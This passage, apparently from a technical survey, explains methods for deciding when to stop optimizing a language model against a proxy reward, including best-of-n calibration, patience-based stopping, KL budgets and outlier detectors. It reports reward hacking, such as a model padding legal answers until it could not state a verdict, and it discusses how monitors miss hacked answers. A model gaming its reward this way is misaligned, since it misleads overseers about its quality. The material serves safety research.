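The integral in step 3 is the slope of f(n), so it is zero at the peak. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for answers above position e^(−1/n) and negative for those below it. Raising n therefore shifts probability from the lower group to the higher one, and the peak is where this shift stops increasing f(n). The slope is also zero at the bottom of a curve that falls and then rises, so a developer should check that f(n) is higher at the solution than at nearby values of n.

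The true scores might come from a strong AI judge, or from a reward model that is too expensive to run on every answer. Khalaf and colleagues say the calibration needs to be done only once.

As an example, let r(u) = u − u^20. True reward rises with the proxy over most of the ranking, peaks for answers at about the 85th percentile, and falls to zero at the very top. The average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so

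f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20).

The slope is zero at n = √20, or about 4.5.

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.576 | 0.223 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, and any n from 3 to 8 gives at least 0.60, so a rough calibration would be enough here. However, n = 64 does much worse than taking a single answer.

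Locating the best n takes more true scores when that n is large. Half of the answers that best-of-5 selects come from the top 13% of the proxy ranking, and a sample of 100 answers contains about 13 from that range. For best-of-64, half come from the top 1.1%, and the same sample contains about one. A small sample can therefore locate a peak at a small n but gives little information about a peak at a large n.

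Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They treated one reward model's scores as the true reward and made a proxy by reversing the order of the top-scoring answers. HedgeTune found the peak in true reward for best-of-n. They also tested soft best-of-n, which picks among the n answers at random but favours those with higher proxy scores. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen strength of preference scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. The theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n, and they report that the calculation for it is less stable.

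A second test used trained proxies with 44 million parameters and treated a separate reward model as the true reward. In some runs the true reward peaked, and the researchers could choose a setting at the peak. In others the proxy was misleading from the start, so the best choice was the reference policy. But the researchers had true scores for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about ten million scores, and report finding good settings by ordinary parameter search. The test therefore doesn't show how well HedgeTune works with a few hundred true scores.

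### What survives a change of model, prompts or optimizer?

A calibration describes only the answers in its sample, so the best n can change when the model does. Suppose a new version of the model exposes the proxy's errors sooner, so that r(u) = u − u^5. The best n is now 2, and keeping the old n of 5 gives a score of 0.333, the same as a single answer, so all the benefit of selection is lost. If the errors instead appear later, with r(u) = u − u^100, the best n is 10. Keeping n = 5 then gives a score of 0.786, only slightly below the best score of 0.818.

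Averaging over prompts can hide the same problem. If half of the prompts follow the first formula and half the second, the best shared n is 5, which again does not help the first half.

Khattar and colleagues tested how well a calibration transfers between tasks. Their verifier added a safety score and a progress score, and they refitted the weights on three task cases. In tasks near simulated people, as N rose from 30 to 75, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% with the original weights but rose from 80% to 86% with the new ones. Across all 57 cases not used for fitting, however, safe completion barely changed, from 52.3% to 53.9%. When they gave the verifier the opposite error and refitted the weights, both safe completion and violations got worse.

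Rewriting the prompt can change what a high score means. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a new prompt that raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had learned to copy the expected wording, and its precision in identifying defects did not improve. A calibration from the old prompt would have overestimated the quality of those explanations.

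A threshold that works in one environment can fail in a similar one. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) tested a rule that saves computing time by aborting a training run if the agent's estimates of future reward grow too fast early on. For a simulated walking robot, a threshold 5% below the best one lost about 152,000 simulation steps overall, and one 20% above it also lost steps. The best threshold for a different robot was 19% below the first robot's best.

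A stopping point calibrated with best-of-n can partly carry over to another optimizer. Khalaf and colleagues also studied a version of best-of-n in which the number of answers is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If proxy scores are replaced by ranks, this method comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalized policy with the same average proxy score. Developers could therefore also use a batch of answers from the reference policy to help choose the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF. But real reinforcement learning doesn't reach that ideal, and in Gao and colleagues' tests its results were closer to those of best-of-n at equal proxy score than at equal KL divergence. A calibrated limit on proxy score should therefore transfer better than one on KL divergence, as long as training doesn't produce kinds of answer that were missing from the sample.

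### Stopping after several declines

During training, developers can avoid relying on an old sample by measuring each new policy. They save checkpoints of the model at intervals and evaluate each one on held-out tasks. If the score declines k times in a row, where k is called the patience, they stop training and return to the best checkpoint.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, tested this rule in a simulation of a service that trains many models on shared hardware. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, true quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the other 40%, it rose throughout. The service evaluated each RLHF run after every 15% of its training.

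With k = 2, the rule stopped 99.3% of the runs that were going to decline and 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped when the training loss levelled off stopped only 38.3% of the declining runs and 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levelled off at about the same time in both groups.

The rule reacts slowly. If quality peaks 62% of the way through a run, the evaluations at 75% and 90% show the two declines, so stopping then saves only the last tenth of the training. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% for the standard interval and less than 1% for evaluations every 30%. A larger k adds to the delay, and raising it from 2 to 4 reduced the number of stopped runs from 93 to 2 because most runs ended before four declines could occur. The delay wastes computing time, but it doesn't harm the final model if the developer has kept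 the best checkpoint.

Noisy evaluations cause both false alarms and missed declines. When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.05, the share of healthy runs that were stopped rose from 0% to 7.2%, and the share of declining runs that were caught fell from 100% to 88.9%. At 0.12, the shares were 14.0% and 69.6%.

False alarms would be more common in runs that level off, which the simulation did not include. If the true reward has stopped changing and each evaluation has independent noise, three consecutive scores will be in falling order one time in six, and four consecutive scores one time in 24. Over ten evaluations, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77% for k = 2 and 23% for k = 3.

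All of these training curves were artificial. Zhang and colleagues say the main remaining test is to run the rule on records of real training.

A simpler simulation compares stopping on the true reward with stopping on the proxy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, let x be the amount of training and set

proxy reward = 1 − e^(−x), true reward = 1 − e^(−x) − 0.15x.

The true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. In 400 simulated runs with noisy measurements and a patience of 4, stopping on the true reward gave an average true reward of 0.560, at step 9.2 on average. Stopping on the proxy gave 0.547, at step 19.0. The difference is small because this proxy levels off soon after the true reward peaks, so noise soon triggers the stopping rule. Noise would not trigger the rule this way if the proxy kept climbing steeply.

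### Choosing what to measure

A patience rule also depends on how developers define the true reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. They also recorded a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, but did not train on it. The proxy reward rose steadily while the true reward stayed near zero, so the true reward had no peak at which to stop.

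The model was nevertheless getting worse. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, out of 476 training steps. On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2% by the end of training. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, but the proxy rewarded longer ones, so the model filled the available space and usually ran out of tokens before the line where it was supposed to give its answer.

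The true reward reflected little of this because a model that guesses gets about as many answers right as wrong, so its reward averages zero, the same as for not answering. On the 320 questions, the reward fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035. A patience rule with k = 2 applied to accuracy would have stopped at step 45. With 84 questions, however, the first decline in accuracy could have been due to chance, and the best policy may have been the original model.

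Chen and colleagues at Salesforce report similar choices in their own training runs. They trained Nemotron-Super-120B, a language model, to handle requests for which a necessary tool is missing. Its score on a public benchmark peaked at 54.5% at step 15. On 2,450 examples about buying a home, which resembled the training data, its score kept rising from 60.2% to 71.8% at step 35, so the two measurements would have led to different checkpoints.

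In a separate run with Gemma, the overall benchmark score stayed between 59% and 60% from step 25 to step 45. But from step 30 to step 45, scores on two skills that the training did not target fell from 72% to 68% and from 61% to 53%. The paper recommends choosing checkpoints by held-out performance on the task that the model will actually face. Another of its comparisons supports this. One training method scored 99.7% on validation in the training environment but 45% on the benchmark, while another scored 77% on validation and 47.3% on the benchmark.

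Choosing the best of many noisy scores also makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is. On 200 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. Developers can correct for this by retesting the chosen checkpoint on new questions.

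The evaluation must also cover the behaviour that goes wrong. For example, a patience rule based on OpenAI's benchmarks and user trials would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew.

### Estimating the angle from samples

True-reward measurements could also supply the angle θ that Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires. Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances between rewards, called STARC distances. To calculate one:

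1. Remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies rank.
2. Divide each result by its length.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One method for the first step is to choose any policy and replace the reward of each action with R(s, a) − V(s) + γV(s′), averaged over the possible next states s′, where V is the policy's expected return from a state. This new reward measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. A developer can estimate it by running the policy, without knowing the transition probabilities, but needs true rewards for whole runs to estimate V.

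If the first step instead uses the projection M_τ and lengths are Euclidean, the distance is 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the projected angle, so a distance of 1 corresponds to θ = 60 degrees. The sampling method generally gives a somewhat different angle.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret. If training moves to a policy that the proxy rates at least as highly, the loss of true reward is at most a constant times the distance. There are always two policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times the distance. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random processes, the distance computed with the sampling method correlated at 0.86 with the regret from optimizing one reward instead of the other.

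Estimating the distance accurately is harder. In a simulation of a robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a copy that differed only by potential shaping was 0.90 (53 degrees), although the true distance was 0. The researchers think this happened because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise can't cancel out. For the reward and its exact opposite, the estimate was 1.71 (117 degrees) instead of 2 (180 degrees). Noise thus pulled both estimates towards 90 degrees, but the four rewards compared with the original still came out in the right order.

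For a good proxy, this error is safe because the stopping rule only requires an upper bound, but it makes the rule too strict. At 53 degrees, the rule rejects any step that gains less than 80% of the most it could, even though this proxy would be safe to optimize fully.

The number of measurements needed is easier to calculate for a task with a single decision. Suppose half of the possible actions have a true reward of 1 and half have −1, and the proxy also gives only these two scores. A developer samples m actions uniformly and finds that the two rewards agree on all of them. At 95% confidence, the rewards could still disagree on up to about 3/m of all actions. If they disagree on a share p, the cosine of the angle between them is about 1 − 2p.

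| Samples, all in agreement | Largest plausible angle |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20° |
| 1,000 | 6° |
| 10,000 | 2° |

Halving the angle takes four times as many samples. The calculation also relies on the limited range of scores. If the proxy could give one rare action an enormous score, the sample would probably miss that action, and the angle could be much larger.

These samples must cover all states and actions equally, including ones that no sensible policy would reach. People may be unable to judge such states, and for a language model almost all of them would be gibberish. If developers sample only what the model normally does, they learn the correlation under the current policy, which can change as training continues. The angle depends only on the two rewards and the transition probabilities, so an estimate of it stays valid for a new policy or optimizer, but not for a new environment.

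### Asking for information only when the test fails

In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that asks about the true reward only when the stopping rule would end training. It relies on what they call an oracle, which could be a round of human evaluation. Each time the procedure consults the oracle, it receives a better proxy and a smaller upper bound θ. Training starts with a random policy, a random proxy and a bound of 90 degrees, and then proceeds as follows:

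1. Find the direction in the polytope that raises the current proxy fastest.
2. If a step in that direction fails the test for θ, consult the oracle and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, move as far in that direction as the polytope allows.
4. Repeat until no direction raises the proxy.

Suppose the developers of the three-article news app start with clicks as the proxy, and the true reward, learning, is 60 degrees away. The first stretch of training passes the test and raises learning from 18 to 25. The next stretch fails, so they consult the oracle and receive a proxy halfway between clicks and learning, 30 degrees from learning. The best direction is now towards in-depth articles, but it gains only 33% of the maximum per unit of distance, below the 50% threshold. They therefore consult the oracle again and receive a proxy 15 degrees from learning. The same direction now gains 56%, above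 the new threshold of 26%, so training continues until the app shows only in-depth articles. Learning reaches its highest possible value of 45 without ever falling.

The procedure can end before it reaches the best policy for the true reward, although Karwowski and colleagues state that it always ends there. Suppose that sensational articles, in-depth articles and notices have true rewards of 7, 8 and 0. The first proxy from the oracle gives 1 point to sensational articles and nothing to the others, which is about 67 degrees from the true reward. Steepest ascent then goes straight from the random policy to showing only sensational articles. This single stretch passes the test, and afterwards no direction raises the proxy, so the procedure ends with a true reward of 63, whereas showing only in-depth articles would give a true reward of 72.

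The remedy is to keep querying the oracle at that point, and to finish only when the current policy is best under every reward within θ of the proxy. If one policy is strictly better than all others under the true reward, this condition will eventually be met once θ is small enough.

Both versions assume that every bound is correct and that the bounds shrink to zero. Human evaluations contain errors, so repeated rounds may never bring θ below some minimum. The procedure would then stall at the first step that fails the test with θ at that minimum. If the bounds were correct, true reward would not have fallen by then, but the policy could still be far from the best one.

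## Can a stopping point be set without measuring the true reward?

All the methods so far need someone to score at least some answers by the true reward. Sometimes nobody can, for example when an answer is too long or too technical to check. Developers still know how well the proxy predicts held-out labels, how many labels it learned from and how it represents each answer internally. They can use any of these to estimate a stopping point, but they must make an assumption in place of the missing measurement.

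### Accuracy on held-out labels

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labelled data, but a low error on this test does not always make it safe to optimize hard. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but also that, for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret. Similar problems remain if a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

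For a single choice between answers, a short calculation shows how both results can be true. Let ε be the proxy's average error on the test data, and suppose every possible answer makes up at least a share c of those data. Full optimization picks the answer with the highest proxy reward. If this answer is worse than the best one by L, the proxy's errors on the two answers must add up to at least L. These errors contribute at least cL to the average, so

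regret ≤ ε/c.

If the data stay fixed, regret therefore shrinks to zero along with the error. But for any nonzero error, the guarantee disappears if some answer is rare enough. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 0.9, and one answer in 10,000 has a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 1. If the proxy is right about everything else, its average error is 0.0001, but full optimization still picks that answer, with a regret of 0.9. A language model has so many possible answers that c is far too small for the formula to be useful.

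Stopping early helps because it limits how far the policy can move towards the rare answers. Suppose the test data come from the reference policy and no error is larger than 1. The table shows how large the average error can be on the answers of a policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

| KL divergence (nats) | Largest average error, if 0.0001 at the start | Largest average error, if 0.01 at the start |
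|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1 |

The true reward has certainly risen if the proxy gain is larger than the sum of the starting error and the error in the table. This stopping rule would be usable with an extremely accurate proxy and a small KL budget. At 5 nats, even with an average error of 0.0001, most of the policy's answers could be ones that the proxy gets completely wrong.

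The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in language models. Strong optimization pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality mostly determine the score.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* shows that reward models with nearly equal held-out accuracy can produce language models of very different quality. The researchers trained two reward models based on Mistral-7B, the first standard and the second designed to ignore irrelevant features of an answer. On held-out comparisons about helpfulness, the first was right 73.7% of the time and the second 73.6%. They then used each to train a language model without a KL penalty. When GPT-4 compared the two language models' answers to prompts of the same kind, it preferred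 the one trained on the first reward model in 8.6% of cases and the one trained on the second in 75.5%. On less familiar data, the second reward model was only slightly more accurate than the first, scoring 72.1% against 70.0% on one benchmark and 62.2% against 61.8% on another.

A developer who relies on accuracy therefore has to assume that the labels are right and that the test data include enough of the answers the optimized policy will give.

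### The amount of preference data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Aouad and colleagues try to say how much more, using a simplified model of the problem:

- Each possible answer has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- Each prompt makes a random share p of all answers suitable. A larger p means that answers compared for one prompt are more often relevant to another.
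- The data consist of M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt that will come next.
- The reference policy picks a suitable answer without regard to reward, so it scores μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the reference policy must be at most K.

Let Δ be the trained policy's average true reward minus μ. Two separate limits apply to Δ.

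The first comes from the KL budget. For any function f of the chosen answer and its reward, the average of f under the trained policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Take f = t(R − μ), where R is the answer's true reward and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2), so tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

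Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the current prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of about 2pM normal draws. The same calculation, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, shows that this gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Together, the limits are

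Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

If the budget K is below log(1 + 2pM), increasing it might increase the true reward. Above that point, the data set the ceiling, and more optimization can't raise it. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow like log(pM). Ten times as much data adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the budget, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many answers.

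The rule leaves the size of the budget open because nobody observes p. The table gives log(1 + 2pM) in nats for three values.

| Overlap p | 30,000 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 11.0 |

A tenfold error in p matters as much as a tenfold error in the amount of data. A developer could avoid guessing p by using true scores to find the best budget once, then adding 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. But this still requires measuring the true reward once, and it assumes that p stays the same.

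The formula is also only an upper bound, though Aouad and colleagues proved that some choice of comparisons and proxy comes reasonably close to it. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals the full ranking of those answers. The achievable gain then has the same form, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). For 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, that term is 2.0 nats instead of 8.7, so the theory allows a wide range of budgets even if p is known.

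The model also doesn't predict a decline in true reward. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each answer's true reward given the comparisons, so its average always equals the average true reward, and optimizing it too far only wastes effort. Real reward models overrate some answers, and the theorem doesn't give the budget at which those errors begin to outweigh the gains.

### Testing the law

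Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. They repeated the test with an idealized form of KL-penalized training.

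The peak gold reward closely followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are fitted constants. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation across the ten data sizes for every proxy and both optimization methods. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95% to 96%. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse.

A curve in log M, without the square root, fitted almost as well. It explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and slightly more than the square-root curve when that proxy had noisy labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of data. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the square-root curve fitted significantly better.

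These results concern the height of the peak, but setting a stopping point requires knowing its position. The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold scores, and did not test whether stopping at a budget of log(pM) would have found it. The experiment also differs from the theory in how the data help with new prompts. In the theory, rewards are independent, so the data help only if a compared answer suits the new prompt. The experiment compared each sampled answer only once. If the experiment's rewards had been independent, the most anyone could have learned about an answer was that it beat one other, and the average winner of two is only 0.56σ above the mean. Any larger gain would have to come from the reward model's ability to generalize, which the theory represents only through p.

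The law is useful for judging whether more labels are worth buying. If p is 0.01, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on true reward from 3.6σ to 4.2σ. But the law is a scaling rule for an idealized problem and gives no guarantee about a particular proxy.

### When a KL limit gives no protection

The calculation for the KL budget works because the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is finite for a normal distribution. For a heavy-tailed quantity, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, this average is infinite for every positive t, so the calculation gives no limit.

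*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors have such tails, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a tiny KL divergence while their true reward is no higher than the reference policy's.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for x above 1. The reference policy then gives an answer that the proxy overrates by at least a million once in 10¹² tries. Now let a new policy give such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Errors of at least a million average two million, so its average proxy reward rises by about 2,000. Its KL divergence is roughly

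0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) − 0.001 ≈ 0.02 nats.

Errors of 100 million raise the proxy even more per nat. Giving answers with these errors one time in 10,000 raises the proxy by about 20,000 and uses 0.003 nats. The true reward hardly changes in either case, because at least 99.9% of the answers stay the same.

The result depends on how fast the KL divergence needed to make an error common grows with the error's size. Making an answer of probability q common takes about log(1/q) nats per unit of probability. In this example, an error of size x takes about 2 log x nats, which grows much more slowly than x, so larger errors give more proxy reward per nat. With normally distributed errors, the number of nats grows like x², so extreme errors soon give little proxy reward per nat. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward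 has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit.

A real reward model has a highest possible score, which limits the size of its errors. This limit may make the damage worse, because the policy has to repeat the largest error instead of finding rarer and larger ones. If the largest error in the example is a million, a budget of 6 nats lets the policy give answers with that error about 24% of the time. The policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand is only 0.02 nats from the reference policy, but its √χ², the distance used in the correlation-based bound, is about 1,000.

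Researchers can check a proxy for heavy-tailed errors without knowing the true reward, since such errors will usually make the proxy's scores heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found that the reward models they examined were consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future sources of reward may differ.

A developer who relies on a KL budget has to assume both that the proxy's errors have light tails and that they don't favour bad answers. In the five-answer example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, no error was larger than 0.9, so the tails were light, yet the true reward fell from the start of optimization because the proxy overrated the most common answer.

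### How much a proxy conveys about the goal

Another approach is based on how much information the proxy contains about the true reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward. The rewards depend only on the final outcome. The baseline is the best policy available to an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the goal. For example, an untrained robot falls over and does no harm.

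Their first theorem is about an agent with no limit on its optimization. It assumes that different outcomes have independent true rewards, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. For the agent's average true reward to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

D/a bits

of information about the true reward. Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments and taken for the outcome where it is highest. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v, where v is roughly the true reward from maximizing an unrelated goal.

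If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and a is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot of labelling but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement would be prohibitive. They suggest that describing a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices were unattainable. However, pointing to some safe outcome takes far less information than describing a particular one, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The size of the requirement therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

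A later theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns a limited agent. The agent starts from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies and multiplies the probability of each by e^(λ × its proxy return), where λ measures optimization pressure. A small λ keeps the agent close to its starting mixture, much like a strong KL penalty. Under the theorem, for any amount of information above zero, however small, there is a proxy with no more information than that and a positive λ for which the agent beats the baseline. The only other requirement is that the starting policies are not always equally good.

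The proof builds the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small positive number k and adding independent noise. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward initially rises at the rate

k × (the average variance of true return among the starting policies).

The noise is as likely to favour good policies as bad ones, so on average it has no effect on this initial rate. Both k and the variance are positive, so a little optimization must help.

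An invented example shows what determines how much optimization is too much. A robot has 10,000 possible policies, with no way to tell in advance which are harmful. Under 9,900 of them, it achieves little and ends in one of ten equally common ordinary outcomes, five with a true reward of 0.4 and five with 0.6. The other 100 policies each lead to a different drastic outcome with a true reward of 0. The proxy is a tenth of the true reward, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for each outcome.

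A random policy has an average true reward of 0.495. Under full optimization, the robot brings about whichever of the 110 outcomes has the highest proxy reward. Which outcome that is depends mostly on the noise, so about nine times in ten it is drastic, and the average true reward falls to about 0.05. Random behaviour is fairly safe because few policies do anything drastic, even though most of the outcomes a skilled robot could choose are drastic.

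With little optimization pressure, the true reward rises slightly. The highest proxy reward among the 100 drastic outcomes is typically about one point above the highest among the ten ordinary ones, but that drastic outcome starts out 990 times less likely. It becomes more likely than the best-scoring ordinary outcome when e^λ passes about 990, at a λ of about 7. If drastic policies were a thousand times rarer, λ could be about twice as large before this happened. The safe limit therefore depends on how rare harmful policies are at the start and how extreme the proxy's errors can be.

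Goldilocks' Law gives no formula for the best λ and no minimum size for the improvement, which is tiny in this example. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. To apply it to a proxy they already have, developers would need to assume that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the true reward, as the noise in the proof is. Marklund and colleagues describe early stopping and penalties for leaving a base policy as two practical ways to limit an agent, but note that both also limit the value it can produce.

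### Warning signs inside the reward model

Developers can watch for unusual answers during training instead of setting a limit in advance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses a reward model with an information bottleneck. The model turns each answer into 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the reward from those numbers alone. It is trained to predict people's preferences, with a penalty for keeping information about the answer that doesn't help the prediction.

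The detector compares these lists of numbers with those of the initial model, which is the reference policy:

1. Collect answers from the initial model, and calculate the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of their lists.
2. For each answer s from the model in training, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m).
3. Flag the answer if a distance this large would occur less than 1% of the time among the initial model's answers, assuming that their lists follow a normal distribution.
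4. Track the share of answers flagged as training continues.

Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to the usual variation in that direction. If one number usually varies by 10 and an unrelated one by 1, a change of 5 counts as half a unit in the first and five units in the second. With 128 numbers, a typical answer from the initial model is at a distance of about 11.3, and the detector flags any answer beyond about 13.0.

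To check the flags, the researchers asked GPT-4 to label answers as hacked if they were severely repetitive, refused harmless requests out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. They tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on fifteen datasets. In their charts, hacked answers cluster at much larger distances than normal ones, and the share of flagged answers stays low early in training before rising sharply. They don't report how many hacked answers the detector missed or how many normal ones it flagged. GPT-4's labels cover only those three faults, so an answer that flattered the user or confidently stated a falsehood would count as normal.

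The researchers used the flags to stop training in the successful test on Llama2-7B described earlier. But they don't state what share of answers had to be flagged to trigger the stop, so another developer would have to choose one. Without true scores, the only natural reference point is the 1% of the initial model's answers that the detector should flag.

The method also needs a bottleneck reward model. In a standard reward model, outlying answers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking. Developers who optimize a standard model can still monitor the answers with a separate bottleneck model, as the researchers did, but they have to train that second model first.

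An outlier can be a good answer. The distance measures only how much an answer differs from the initial model's, and training is often meant to change the answers. If the initial model could never solve a certain kind of problem, the trained model's first correct solutions might be outliers too. A rule based on flags therefore relies on good answers staying close to the initial model's, which is more plausible for tone and helpfulness than for new skills.

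Bad answers aren't always outliers either. If the initial model already gives a bad answer half the time and the proxy overrates it, training will make that answer more common without producing anything unusual. The bottleneck can also remove the information needed to detect a mistake. If the labellers couldn't see a certain kind of mistake, information about it didn't help predict their preferences, so the reward model's training favoured discarding it.

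Even a large change can be hard to detect if it affects only a few of the numbers. Suppose every answer shifts by three standard deviations in one of 128 independent directions and otherwise varies as before. The average squared distance rises only from 128 to 137, and the share of flagged answers rises from 1% to about 4%. If the proxy were wrong in that direction, nearly all the answers would still pass as normal.
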